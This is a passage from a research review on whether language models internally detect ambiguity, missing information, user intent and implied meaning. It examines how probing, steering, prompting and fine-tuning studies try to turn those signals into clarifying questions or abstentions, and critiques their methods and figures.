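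In other experiments, a probe worked but steering did not. Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, studied whether Gemma 3 4B distinguishes paper gains and losses, which can still change, from realized ones, which are final. People tend to take more risks after a paper loss than after a realized one. The researchers built a vector from 756 pairs of prompts that differed in whether the gain or loss was realized. The vector ranked the two prompts correctly in 91% of 756 other pairs, and in 81% of those that asked for a bet.

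They then added the vector at layer 18 while the model chose a bet between 1 and 1,000 Swiss francs. The median change in the bet was zero at every strength of the added vector. The average bet rose by 7 to 15 francs when they pushed towards "realized", but also by 12 francs when they pushed towards "paper". Pairs of prompts that differed more along the vector didn't differ more in their bets.

Unlike Kwon's vector, Walsh and Barkett's seems to have been roughly natural in size, with strengths up to 150 compared with an average difference of 137 between paper and realized prompts in the betting task. That makes the result more relevant to what the model normally does. But Walsh and Barkett tried only one layer, and Shih and colleagues found that natural-sized changes at one layer can fail even for tasks that a model performs well. The vector also hardly changed the model's answers when it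 was asked directly whether an outcome was paper or realized, a question the model answered correctly only 52% of the time without steering. So the intervention may have been too weak to affect anything.

Llama 3.1 8B has a similar gap on unanswerable questions, such as predictions about the future. A probe at layer 15 separates answerable from unanswerable questions with a balanced accuracy of 97.4%, yet the model declines 24.4% of the unanswerable questions and 27% of the answerable ones, so its refusals don't follow answerability. The unanswerable questions it answers lie slightly further towards the "unanswerable" side of the hidden states than those it declines, which is the opposite of what we would expect if the signal were pushing the model towards declining.

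Some of this has other possible explanations. The answerable questions come from existing quiz datasets, and the model may decline many of them because it doesn't know the answers. The unanswerable ones come from a different source, so the probe may partly detect differences in style or topic. The figures come from probing and behaviour, without any steering, so they can't show whether the direction affects the output.

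### Medical warnings that the model misses

Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, tried to correct a model's mistakes in medical triage. Qwen 2.5 7B was given 400 patient messages and case descriptions and asked to recommend what to do. It flagged 45% of the 144 cases that involved a hazard, while probes on its hidden states detected hazards with an AUROC of 0.98. The researchers describe the difference as a 53-point gap between what the model knows and what it does.

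The real gap is probably much smaller. AUROC measures how well a probe ranks cases, while the share of hazards flagged also depends on how cautious the model is, so subtracting one from the other doesn't mean much. The researchers also scored replies by searching for phrases such as "call your doctor", so they missed replies that advised staff to contact the patient's doctor. A better list of phrases raised detection from 45% to 73%.

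The probe's task may also have been easy. A physician wrote 92% of the hazard cases for the study, while 73% of the harmless ones were real patient messages. A classifier that identified only the source of each case would have an AUROC of about 0.83. The probe already scored 0.96 at the first layer, before the model could have done much medical reasoning. As in Zhang and colleagues' study, the probe used hidden states averaged over all tokens, which can reveal the length of the text.

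Basu and colleagues' best steering vector was the difference between the hidden states for hazards the model had caught and those it had missed. At the standard strength, it corrected 5 of the 79 misses but made the model miss 5 of the 65 hazards it had caught. A random vector corrected 7 and lost 7. At five times the strength, the steering vector gained a net 10 cases and a random one lost a net 6, so the vector's direction probably matters. At ten times the strength, the steering vector corrected 19 and lost 4, but the researchers ran out of computing time to test a random vector at that strength. They report these results only for hazards, so the stronger vector may also have raised false alarms on harmless messages.

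Two other methods did worse. The first used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks hidden states into thousands of separate features, to find 3,695 features associated with hazards. Setting the top 20 to the levels they had when the model caught a hazard, or to twice those levels, changed none of the model's decisions. The second method was tested in Steerling-8B, a model built to pass information through named concepts. Changing the concepts linked to hazards worked no better than changing random ones.

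The results show that a probe can be accurate without providing an easy way to correct the model. But experiments on two models and one medical task can't support the paper's suggestion that steering has fundamental limitations, especially since the stronger vector fixed a quarter of the misses.

### Missing, unused or outweighed

Kwon's main result suggests that the models use their internal signal of the user's intent, but that other tendencies outweigh it. The three models that gave unwanted feedback gave much more to people who asked for it, so the intent was affecting their replies. Pushing the hidden states harder gradually reduced the feedback, and an explicit instruction was enough to overcome the models' habit of giving it. The failed experiment on support and help fits better with a signal that the models don't use. Probes could detect the intent, but it had little effect on the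 replies, and the learned vector did no better than random ones.

In Basu and colleagues' results, too, the signal looks more outweighed than unused. By the original scoring, Qwen flagged 45% of hazards and 16% of harmless messages. But in the physician-written cases the rates were 47% and 32%, so some of the difference between the two rates was due to the source of the text. For many of the missed hazards, the model may have had no useful signal to act on.

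The strongest evidence for an unused signal is that Llama declined answerable questions as often as unanswerable ones. But if the probe detected only the source of the questions, Llama may not have the signal at all. Walsh and Barkett's null result is only weak evidence for an unused signal, because they tested a single layer. It also isn't obvious that a model should bet differently after a realized loss just because people do.

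For ambiguity itself, Zhang and colleagues' steering results don't favour any of the three explanations, because steering could make models withhold answers even if they had no representation of ambiguity. Riedler and colleagues' results are more useful. With the instruction alone, Qwen3-VL asked for clarification on about 44% of ambiguous questions and, judging by its overall accuracy, about 18% of clear ones. It therefore had some information about which questions were ambiguous, at least once the prompt mentioned ambiguity. The instruction could have overcome a preference for answering, connected an unused signal to the output, or led the model to start looking for other readings.

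Removing a probe's direction from the hidden states would separate these possibilities better than steering does. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes earlier work in which Elazar and colleagues did this, but none of these steering studies did it for ambiguity. Researchers could remove the ambiguity direction from Qwen3-VL while keeping the instruction to ask for clarification. If the model then asked about ambiguous and clear questions equally often, its own signal must have been guiding its choices.

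## Prompting models to ask, and using a probe to decide when to ask

Unlike steering, prompting doesn't require access to a model's weights. A prompt can allow the model to ask for clarification, tell it to check for ambiguity before answering, show it worked examples of ambiguous and clear questions, or have it reason step by step. Researchers often combine these methods, so it can be hard to tell which one changed the model's behavior.

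### The first methods

*CLAM* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2022) first shows a model a few questions labelled as ambiguous or clear, followed by the user's question, and measures how much probability the model gives to the label "ambiguous". If the question seems ambiguous, *CLAM* then prompts the model to write a clarifying question, and the model answers the original question once it has the user's reply.

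They tested this on text-davinci-002, an early OpenAI model, with 200 trivia questions and a vaguer version of each. For example, "Where in England was Dame Judi Dench born?" became "Where in England was she born?" A second model that could see the original question played the user. The researchers compared CLAM with the model's default behaviour, a plain instruction to ask if a question was ambiguous, and a prompt that made the model ask every time. These are the percentages of correct answers, with different penalties for asking about a clear question:

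| Method | No penalty | Answer worth 20% less | Answer worth 50% less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 34.3 | 34.3 | 34.3 |
| Plain instruction | 37.5 | 37.5 | 37.5 |
| Always ask | 53.5 | 48.3 | 40.4 |
| CLAM | 54.8 | 54.4 | 53.9 |

With the plain instruction, the model never asked about clear questions and rarely asked about ambiguous ones. Always asking did nearly as well as CLAM when unnecessary clarifying questions weren't penalized. The largest penalty lowered the score by 0.9 points for CLAM and 13.1 for always asking, which suggests that CLAM asked about roughly 7% of the clear questions (0.9 / 13.1).

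Kuhn and colleagues inferred that models can detect ambiguous questions but don't normally ask about them, perhaps because their training data contains few conversations with clarifying questions. However, one ambiguous worked example in the prompt mentioned "this ocean" without naming an ocean, and the test questions omitted the same kind of information. The model may have learned from the prompt to look for references to things that haven't been named, which wouldn't help with the MVP question.

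In *CLAMBER*, Zhang, Qin and colleagues (2024) found much smaller benefits on more varied questions. Their benchmark has eight categories, including words with two meanings, missing times or places, and invented entities that no model could have learned about. They gave models two worked examples, a request to analyse the ambiguity before deciding, or both. ChatGPT labelled 54% of questions correctly with neither, 57% with the request alone, 52% with the examples alone and 54% with both. Guessing would give about 50%. ChatGPT needed around 12 examples to do better than it did with none. The smaller models called most questions ambiguous, including clear ones.

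The prompts improved the content of ChatGPT's clarifying questions a little more. Human judges found 46% of the questions helpful with neither addition and 53% with both. These models are now very old, though researchers still use CLAM as a baseline, as in *CLEAT*.

### Permission and instructions in newer models

*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025) found a larger effect from permission to ask. It tested models on 654 pictures, each paired with an instruction that had a hidden flaw. In 82 cases the flaw was an ambiguous reference, such as "the computer" when the picture shows several. By default, GPT-4o dealt with the flaw in 35% of all cases and o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, in 31%. A prompt that allowed one clarifying question in place of an answer raised GPT-4o's score by 23 points. When the prompt required a question, over 94% of both models' questions were relevant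 to the flaw.

Every test case was flawed, so these results include no false-alarm rate. A model required to ask would also ask about every clear instruction. The high scores suggest that the models can work out what to ask when required to, but not that they can decide when to ask. The researchers' recognition test has the same weakness. o3 scored 98% when asked whether an ambiguous instruction could refer to several things, but "yes" was always the right answer.

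Yan and colleagues also tried telling the models to be cautious and to question the user's request where necessary. This raised both models' overall scores by about 15 points, but on ambiguous references o3's score fell by 1 point and GPT-4o's by 7. The prompt seems to have made the models more willing to object to impossible or contradictory requests, but no better at noticing when a reference could have more than one meaning.

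*Reference Games as a Testbed for the Alignment of Model Uncertainty* (2026) gives better evidence of selective asking. In its task, a model has to work out which of several items a speaker is describing. GPT-5-mini asked for clarification in 6% of cases in the easiest condition and 17% in the harder ones. Its accuracy on the cases it asked about was 71%, compared with 91% overall, so it tended to ask where it was more likely to be wrong. But giving it people's answers to its questions did not improve its final accuracy.

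Explicitly instructing models to look out for ambiguity or missing information has had mixed results. Kirichenko and colleagues used a system prompt describing situations in which a model shouldn't give a definite answer, and it increased abstention without much loss of precision. By contrast, *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) reports that prompted models either asked about every query or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information. Riedler and colleagues' instruction had an intermediate effect, making Qwen3-VL ask more often about ambiguous questions than about clear ones. Kwon's vague instruction to consider what the person wanted seemed to backfire.

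### Reasoning step by step

In Yan and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o acted on ambiguity less often when told to think step by step. Its reasoning identified the flaw in 41% of cases, but its final answers did so in only 18%, about half the default rate. o3 had a similar gap of 15 points between its reasoning and its answers.

Reasoning led models to ask more questions in the Minecraft dialogues that Madge and colleagues studied. Llama 2 13B asked 276 questions by default, 303 when told to reason, and 327 when the prompt also included a worked example of reasoning. A small DeepSeek model trained to reason asked 354. These totals include every kind of question, so many of the extra questions may have been unnecessary.

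Training a model to reason seems to make it less likely to abstain. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two open reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from, and found that the reasoning models abstained 24% less on unanswerable questions, on average. They also varied how long one of the reasoning models, s1.1, could reason, from 512 to 4,096 tokens. More reasoning made it better at answerable problems, but its abstention on unanswerable ones stayed the same or got worse.

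Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, tested a prompt that warned that information might be missing and told the model to abstain and stop reasoning if so. Even with this prompt, reasoning models were worse at abstaining than at answering, while the ordinary versions of the same models were better at abstaining. Some of this difference may come from the ordinary models abstaining more readily in general. The study doesn't give a false-alarm rate, because its accuracy on answerable questions counts wrong answers and needless abstentions together.

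The reasoning models typically identified the missing information within the first quarter of their reasoning and then carried on. Failure to detect missing information can't explain these cases, just as it can't explain why the shopping agent bought something after writing that it had no task.

### What a successful prompt shows

If a prompt makes a model ask for clarification on the MVP question but not on the NBA version, the prompt may have let the model act on a signal it already had. Or, like Su and Cardie's judging prompt, it may have made the model search for other readings. Worked examples can also teach the model what the annotators count as ambiguous.

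One way to separate these explanations is to put the instruction after the question. The instruction then can't affect the question's hidden states, so the model must have computed any ambiguity signal in them before reading the instruction. Researchers could find this signal with a probe, remove it from the question's tokens, and check whether the model still asks selectively. If it doesn't, the model was using the existing signal to follow the instruction. If it does, it probably worked out the ambiguity after reading the instruction, although the removal could also have missed a second copy of the signal.

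This test doesn't work with a system prompt, because an instruction that comes first can change the hidden states of every token after it. None of the prompting studies above ran the test with the instruction last.

### Interrupting a model's reasoning

Researchers can also build a system that reads the model's internal signal and responds to it, rather than prompting the model to use that signal itself. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) did this for maths problems, many of which lacked a necessary value or definition. The prompt already included an instruction to reply "I don't know" when a problem lacked information.

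The researchers trained a probe on 2,000 pairs of answerable and unanswerable problems. As a model reasons, the system averages the probe's predictions so far and checks the result at natural breaks, such as when the model writes "wait". If the average passes a threshold, the system inserts a message into the reasoning. The message warns that information may be missing and orders the model to stop and reply "I don't know" if its reasoning depends on anything undefined. These are the results on 284 unanswerable and 284 answerable problems:

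| Model | Abstained when unanswerable, before | After | Correct when answerable, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 16.9% | 60.9% | 62.0% | 60.9% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 21.1% | 73.9% | 69.7% | 67.3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 37.0% | 74.3% | 70.4% | 68.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 47.2% | 75.3% | 60.9% | 61.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 54.2% | 78.2% | 66.6% | 65.0% |

Abstention rose a lot, and accuracy on answerable problems fell by at most 2.5 points. Including answerable problems makes this test much more informative than one with only flawed inputs.

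The probe was also a better trigger than the model's own answers. In one comparison, the system stopped the model at each break, made it answer, and inserted the message if the answer was "I don't know". R1-Distill-Qwen-7B abstained on 42% of the unanswerable problems with this trigger, compared with 74% with the probe.

However, much of the abstention was due to the message itself. When the system cut the Llama model's reasoning short without inserting the message, abstention reached only 26%. A useful control would insert the same message into every problem at a fixed point. If accuracy on answerable problems did not drop, the probe would be unnecessary.

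The system also produces refusals rather than clarifying questions. But the Llama model correctly explained what was wrong with 53% of the unanswerable problems, and it would be easy to turn many of these explanations into questions. *What Am I Missing?* (2026) describes a system that does lead to questions. It uses a probe to decide when a model should consult a teacher. But that probe predicts whether the model's answer will be correct, so it can also send the model to the teacher when a problem is clear but too hard for it.

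### A probe for vague medical questions

The most direct attempt to use a probe to trigger clarifying questions is in medicine. In *Mind the Ambiguity*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) took multiple-choice questions from three medical datasets and had a language model, such as GPT-4o, rewrite each one to be vaguer. The model could leave out clinical details, replace precise terms with general ones, or introduce a mild contradiction. The resulting benchmark, CV-MedBench, has 5,029 test questions in both clear and vague versions. Two people checked 200 of the rewrites and judged 96% of them ambiguous.

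Most of these rewrites are underspecified in this report's terms, and the contradictory ones may be neither underspecified nor ambiguous.

The researchers' "AU-Probe" is a linear probe on the hidden state of the last token in the prompt. (AU stands for aleatoric uncertainty, the kind due to ambiguity.) They trained it on a few hundred pairs from two of the datasets, MedQA and MedMCQA, and used the layer that worked best for each model. For comparison, they asked the models to rate the clarity of each question. The table gives the AUROC for both methods:

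| Model | Probe, MedQA | Probe, MedMCQA | Probe, MedExQA | Model's own rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.71–0.83 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.989 | 0.969 | 0.887 | 0.60–0.75 |
| Bio-Medical-Llama-3 8B | 0.998 | 0.991 | 0.955 | 0.55–0.56 |
| BioMistral 7B | 1.000 | 0.996 | 0.978 | 0.44–0.76 |

In the full system, the probe scores each question before the model answers. If the score is above 0.5, the system asks the user for more detail. The researchers chose this threshold from five candidates because it gave the best accuracy on validation questions.

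### What the 9.48% gain measures

The paper reports that the system improved accuracy by an average of 9.48 percentage points across four models and three datasets, compared with the same models answering the vague questions without clarification. Gains ranged from 4.8 points for BioMistral on MedQA to 17.5 points for Bio-Medical-Llama on MedMCQA.

When the probe flagged a vague question in this experiment, the researchers replaced it with the original clear version, so no user, real or simulated, answered a clarifying question. The substitution assumes that the system asks for exactly the right details and that the user supplies all of them in the language of a medical exam. A real patient may not know their blood pressure or whether they have "costovertebral angle tenderness".

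The test also contained only vague questions, so asking too often could not lower the system's score. Suppose a model gets 50% of the vague questions right and 60% of the original, clear versions. A system that always asked would gain the full 10 points, and one that asked about a random half of the questions would gain about 5. The study doesn't include either comparison. The reported gain therefore depends mostly on how much easier the original questions are and how many questions the probe flags, not on whether the probe avoids flagging clear questions.

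This also makes the comparison with the models' own ratings hard to interpret. Using those ratings to decide when to clarify, with the same threshold of 0.5, raised accuracy by only 3.7 points on average. The ratings separated vague from clear questions less well, but they may also have passed the threshold less often, which would lower the gain in this test however well they separated the questions.

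Giving every method the same number of clarifications, as Zhang and Choi did, would fix the problem. When they allowed clarification on only 10% of inputs, their method could double the gain from choosing inputs at random. A fair test of the medical probe would use a similar limit and a mixture of vague and clear questions.

### Vagueness or the style of the rewriting

An AUROC of almost 1 is suspiciously high for something as disputed as ambiguity. The probe may be able to tell the versions apart by length and wording, judging from the example that the researchers print. The clear question, at 95 words, describes a 23-year-old woman who is 22 weeks pregnant, lists her vital signs and examination results, and ends "Which of the following is the best treatment for this patient?" The vague version has 37 words, contains no numbers or technical terms, and ends "What is the best way to help her?"

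A probe could separate these texts by their length, whether they contain numbers, or whether they read like an exam or like GPT-4o imitating a patient. Reading only the last token avoids the problem with averaging, but the probe could still rely on these cues.

Liu, Li and colleagues point out that the probe also works on MedExQA, which they didn't use for training and which covers different medical specialties. This rules out a cue specific to one set of exam questions, but the probe could still be detecting the rewriting style, because the same prompt produced the vague versions in all three datasets. Even 2% of the training set was enough for the probe to beat the other methods, as we would expect if it had found an obvious difference in style.

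In one example, however, the researchers asked about an itchy rash in everyday language, and the probe for Llama gave the question a score of 0.82. When they added that the rash had appeared the day before, after use of a new scented lotion, and wasn't painful or spreading, the score fell to 0.39. Both versions were informal, so the probe wasn't just detecting exam language, but the second version was also longer, which may have affected the score.

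The researchers could test this by having GPT-4o rewrite the clear questions in plain language while keeping every detail. If the probe flagged these rewrites, it would be detecting style. They could also keep the exam language and delete one crucial fact. If the question about the 23-year-old didn't mention her pregnancy, it would still be long, technical and full of numbers, but a doctor would need to ask whether she was pregnant before choosing an antibiotic. A probe that detects missing information should distinguish this version from the original, at least if the model represents the difference.

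### Whether the model acts or the system acts for it

In the medical system, separate software, rather than the language model, compares the probe's score with 0.5 to determine whether to send a request for clarification. The model is unchanged, so if the probe misses a vague question, the model answers it as it would have without the probe.

A hospital could lower the threshold to catch more vague questions without retraining the model. But a single score doesn't identify what information is missing. In the rash example, the system asked all at once for the person's age, how long the symptoms had lasted, any related symptoms, medical history, medications and recent exposures. A model that acted on its own representation of what was missing could have asked only whether anything new had touched the skin.

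The system's success also wouldn't show that the language model has a useful internal signal, because a small classifier that reads only the question's text might do just as well, particularly if the question's style indicates whether to ask. The maths system is an intermediate case, since its probe decides when to interrupt, but the model reads the inserted message and can still solve the problem, as it usually does when the problem is answerable.

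To show that a model acts on its own signal, a study would have to link the signal to the model's unaided behaviour. *Generation Space Size* (2025) comes closer to this. It uses EigenScore, a measure of how widely a model's hidden states vary across several sampled replies to the same prompt. Scores differed between prompts that needed clarification and prompts that didn't. Among the ambiguous prompts, scores were higher when at least one of ten replies contained a clarifying question.

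That could mean that a model asks when its internal uncertainty is high. The asking could also be producing the high score, because a set of replies is more varied when some ask a question and others answer. Measuring the variation only among replies that contain no clarifying question would remove this effect.

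## Fine-tuning and pragmatic inference

A model doesn't need to ask about an ambiguous request if it can work out what the user meant from the words and their context. This is called pragmatic inference. Suppose a user has been chatting about LeBron James and then asks who won MVP at the 2018 All-Star game. The user almost certainly means basketball, and asking which league would be annoying. Without the earlier conversation, the model can't tell which league the user means, so asking makes more sense. A model that is bad at pragmatic inference may ask in the first case or guess in the second.

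Research on pragmatic inference also includes comparisons of the same models before and after fine-tuning, which research on ambiguity mostly lacks. These comparisons can help show whether fine-tuning gives a model a new ability or gets it to use one it already had.

### A yes-or-no test of implied meaning

If someone answers "Did you leave fingerprints?" with "I wore gloves", they mean no without stating it. Linguists call this an implicature. Ruis, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *The Goldilocks of Pragmatic Understanding*, tested models on 600 short exchanges in which the reply implied yes or no. In one, Esther invites Juan to a party on Friday and Juan replies "I have to work". The researchers wrote out each exchange twice, once ending "which means no" and once ending "which means yes". A model was right if

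p(text with the correct ending) > p(text with the wrong ending)

Guessing would give 50%. ChatGPT and GPT-4 didn't reveal their probabilities, so they had to write the answer instead.

The researchers compared four groups of models. Base models had only learned to predict text. BlenderBot had further training on conversations. T0 and Flan-T5 had learned to follow instructions, but from data with a single instruction for each whole dataset. The fourth group, from OpenAI and Cohere, had learned from data in which every example had its own instruction. These are some of the results, averaged over six wordings of the prompt:

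| Training | Model | No examples | Five examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | GPT-3 175B | 57.7% | 68.7% |
| Base | Cohere 52B | 58.5% | 65.1% |
| Conversations | BlenderBot 2.7B | 53.4% | 53.3% |
| One instruction per dataset | T0 11B | 55.6% | 47.0% |
| One instruction per dataset | Flan-T5 11B | 60.8% | 61.7% |
| One instruction per example | Cohere-command 52B | 60.2% | 75.4% |
| One instruction per example | text-davinci-003 | 71.2% | 79.7% |
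| One instruction per example | GPT-4 | 81.8% | 82.0% |

People averaged 86.2%. Instruction tuning was evidently not enough by itself, since Flan-T5 did no better than the best base model when neither was given examples. The type of tuning seemed to matter more, but OpenAI did not disclose its training methods, so its models may have done well for other reasons.

Cohere's two models allow the cleanest comparison because they differ only in instruction tuning. With no examples in the prompt, tuning changed accuracy by less than 2 percentage points. With one example, the tuned model scored about 10 points higher (72.8% against 63.0%). One example is unlikely to teach a model about implicature, so Ruis and colleagues suspected that it mainly showed the model how to answer. They tested this on Cohere's tuned model and text-davinci-001 by giving the examples random labels, and accuracy did not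 fall.

Some of the low scores may also reflect a preference for one word. With five examples, BlenderBot scored 53.3% and T0 scored 47.0%, and neither score varied much with the wording of the prompt. The two scores sum to about 100%, as they would if one model nearly always preferred "yes" and the other nearly always preferred "no". A model with such a preference will fail the test whether or not it represents what the speaker meant.

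Writing out their reasoning before answering helped some models. It raised GPT-4's accuracy from 82.0% to 86.5%, about the same as the average person's, but lowered text-davinci-001's from 74.5% to 67.3%. Models kept getting one exchange wrong, in which someone asks whether there is a bus to the station. The reply, "You can't rely on it", implies that there is one. GPT-4 got this wrong with all six wordings, but right with five when it reasoned first.

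### Pragmatic ability at each stage of training

Newer base models do much better on this test. Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *The Pragmatic Mind of Machines*, repeated it without examples and found that OLMo-2 7B scored 71.7% and OLMo-2 32B scored 75.5%. Even Qwen3 0.6B, which is far smaller than GPT-3, scored 63.8%. So it is no longer true that base models perform close to chance, although the test has been public for years and some of these models may have seen it in training. Researchers could check this for OLMo because its developer, Ai2, publishes the training data.

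Some pragmatic ability seems to come from training on more text. *Are BabyLMs Deaf to Gricean Maxims?* (2025) found that very small models improved when their training data grew from under 10 million tokens to under 100 million, though they still performed worse than children.

Yu and colleagues also wanted a test with more than two possible answers. In their dataset, AltPrag, each item has two replies that mean roughly the same thing but have different social effects. For example, someone leaving work on a Friday is asked "Are you going to the gym?" They could say yes and admit they have been slacking off, or joke "Do I ever do anything else on a Friday?" The model has to explain what the speaker intended by one reply and why they might prefer it to the other. GPT-4.1 compares the explanation with a reference that GPT-4o wrote and three people approved.

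The researchers tested 22 models. Eighteen of them were six models at three stages of training: the base model, the model after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and the model after direct preference optimisation (DPO). The other four were Qwen3 base models. SFT trains a model to reproduce example replies. DPO uses pairs of replies, one preferred and one rejected, and minimises

loss = −log σ(β[ψ(preferred) − ψ(rejected)])

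ψ(y) = log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x))

where π(y | x) is the probability that the model gives reply y to prompt x, and π₀(y | x) is the same probability before DPO. ψ is therefore positive for a reply that has become more likely. The loss falls when the preferred reply gains on the rejected one, and β controls how closely training keeps the model to its starting point.

Base models with 7 to 8 billion parameters scored around 6 out of 10, and most models scored 8 or more after DPO. GPT-4.1 also compared explanations from different stages directly. The table shows how often it preferred the later stage:

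| Model | SFT preferred to base | DPO preferred to SFT |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 7B | 73.1% | 80.2% |
| OLMo-2 13B | 72.4% | 76.9% |
| OLMo-2 32B | 43.2% | 92.3% |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 67.6% | 55.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73.7% | 68.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 61.3% | 90.4% |

Each stage usually helped, but SFT made OLMo-2 32B's explanations slightly worse. All six models were trained with recipes from Ai2, so other developers' recipes might have different effects.

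It is unclear how much of the improvement was in understanding the speaker and how much was in writing explanations. In one of Yu and colleagues' examples, a painter asks his brother to move a ladder, and one possible reply ends "I'll move it now." The base version of OLMo-2 7B wrote that this reply didn't necessarily offer to move the ladder. The SFT version wrote a better explanation, but it avoided the mistake by not discussing that reply, so its explanation gives no evidence that it understood the reply.

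DPO also trains models to write text that evaluators prefer, so GPT-4.1 may have been rewarding style. Its judgements agreed reasonably well with those of two trained annotators (kappas of 0.56 to 0.73), but a polished explanation can sway people too.

### Where newer models stand

Some fairly small open models now match people on the yes-or-no test. *PragReST* (Park, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen3-14B scored 82.7% as released and 86.5% after extra training in pragmatic inference, compared with 86.2% for people. The strongest current models have probably reached the same ceiling, so the test is no longer much use for comparing them.

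A model with a high score may not act on what it infers. In *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?*, Sieker and Zarrieß (2026) compared how well models judge whether language is pragmatically appropriate with how well they produce appropriate language. Many models were substantially better at judging. Su and Cardie found a similar gap between calling a question ambiguous and asking about it. A model could correctly infer what Juan means by "I have to work" and still write him an unsuitable reply.

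### Training on explanations of implied meaning

Sravanthi, Maharaj and colleagues (2025), in *Understand the Implication*, trained three small models on about 45,000 questions with indirect answers. In one condition, the models learned only whether each answer meant yes or no. In another, they also learned to write out the reasoning first, using explanations that GPT-4o mini had generated. For DPO, the researchers paired these with wrong explanations based on a linguist's templates. The table gives average F1 scores on new items from the same collections:

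| Model | Before training | SFT, labels | SFT, labels and reasoning | DPO, labels | DPO, labels and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 56.5% | 44.8% | 82.3% | 67.9% | 81.9% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 70.9% | 71.4% | 78.4% | 80.8% | 82.1% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 69.6% | 82.2% | 93.3% | 88.5% | 84.2% |

The reasoning helped in five of the six comparisons. To see whether this carried over to other kinds of pragmatic inference, Sravanthi and colleagues tested Gemma on presuppositions, which are things a speaker takes for granted, as "Sam stopped smoking" presupposes that Sam used to smoke. SFT with reasoning raised Gemma's F1 from 17% to 44%, but its recall, averaged over the possible answers, rose only from 51% to 58%. These figures suggest that there were two possible answers. If so, guessing would give 50% recall, and most of the F1 gain would come from Gemma no longer giving the same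 answer nearly every time.

The largest gain was in working out what a word or phrase refers to, where F1 rose from 16% to 69%. After SFT on labels alone, F1 was only 4%. Guessing would normally score higher, so the model was probably not giving answers in the expected form. Again, some of the gain may come from learning how to respond to the test.

Gemma also improved from 61% to 76% on the test that Ruis and colleagues used. But the test wasn't really new material, because some of the training data consisted of its questions with newly written answers. When Park and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B the same way, its accuracy on that test rose from 80.3% to 82.8%, but its accuracy on PragMega, a broader test of pragmatic understanding, fell from 73.4% to 69.8%. The drop is within the margin of error, but there is no sign of a general improvement.

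Preference tuning has had mixed results as well. According to Yu and colleagues, Wu and colleagues found in 2024 that it could improve pragmatic ability without harming general performance. Park and colleagues adapted this method to Qwen3-8B, using social questions with human answers. The model's score on PragMega fell to 67.5%, and its score on the yes-or-no test hardly changed. The method was designed for models that don't reason before answering, so the adaptation may have caused the poor results.

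### Training on a model's own examples

Park and colleagues' own method, PragReST, doesn't use human labels or a stronger model. For the Qwen3-14B version, the model first wrote 6,000 short situations, each with a question about what someone meant and an answer. It then judged the quality of these items, and the researchers kept the half it was most confident about.

Next, Park and colleagues prompted the model to answer these questions by considering what else the speaker could have said. They call this counterfactual reasoning. For example, if Juan had been free on Friday, he would probably have said yes, so his mention of work suggests that he can't come. They then trained the model to produce the same reasoning without the prompt, using 2,759 answers that the model had judged correct. Finally, they used reinforcement learning to reward further answers that the model judged correct.

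They also trained a version with a general instruction to reason about pragmatic meaning in place of the counterfactual one. These are the accuracies for Qwen3-14B:

| Test | Before training | General instruction | Counterfactual instruction | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PragMega | 81.7% | 84.6% | 85.8% | 86.4% |
| Yes-or-no implicatures | 82.7% | 84.3% | 86.5% | 86.2% |
| MetoQA | 71.8% | 76.2% | 80.3% | 80.0% |

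The average gain was 5.5 points with the counterfactual instruction and 3.0 with the general one. Three further training runs averaged 85.1% on the yes-or-no test, so the 86.5% result may be slightly high by chance. Models from two other families, Gemma 4 and GPT-OSS, improved by similar amounts.

The best evidence of transfer is the result on MetoQA, which tests metonymy, as when "the White House" means the president's staff. The model improved more on MetoQA than on the other two tests, even though metonymy wasn't one of the six categories it had to write about. However, metonymy is fairly closely related to metaphor, which was one of the categories.

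This training might not make a model better at deciding when to ask for clarification, and could make it worse. The model discarded ambiguous items when it checked its own data, so it trained only on cases with an intended meaning to find. On PragMega, it made about half as many errors from missing the speaker's intention or reading too literally, but no fewer from inferring something the context didn't support. In the All-Star question, an error of that last kind would be confidently deciding that the user meant basketball.

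### Did training unlock an ability or teach one?

These gains could mean that the models already represented what speakers meant and learned to use it during training. They could also come from learning a new ability, learning the expected form of answer, or training on material that resembles the test.

The experiment with random labels shows that learning the form of the answer explains part of the results. How researchers measure the answer may matter too. In *Understanding Conversational Implicatures in Humans and LLMs*, Kang (2026) found that models did better when they chose an interpretation than when Kang compared the probabilities of the two options. However, Kang used GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash for the first measure and two much older, smaller models for the second, so the choice of models could explain the entire difference.

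Qwen3-8B improved after training on data like Sravanthi and colleagues', and a good explanation is that the training data resembled the test. This explanation is less convincing for PragReST, where the model wrote its own training items and improved on several tests.

PragReST is also the best evidence here for unlocking. Its correct answers came from the model itself, so the model must already have been able to produce them when prompted. The researchers did supply help, including descriptions of the six categories and an instruction to consider alternatives. That instruction may have taught the model a useful procedure, but it contained no information about what Juan's reply meant. By contrast, Sravanthi and colleagues' explanations came from a stronger model, so training on them could have taught the small models inferences they couldn't make before.

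Prompting can also improve pragmatic inference without changing the model. *Pragmatic Theories Enhance Understanding of Implied Meanings in LLMs* (2025) reports that models understand implied meaning better when the prompt includes theories of pragmatics. This suggests that at least some of the ability is available before extra training. A useful comparison for PragReST would be the model before PragReST training, given the counterfactual instruction at test time. If it did as well as the trained model, training would have added little ability, though it would still save users from writing a longer prompt.

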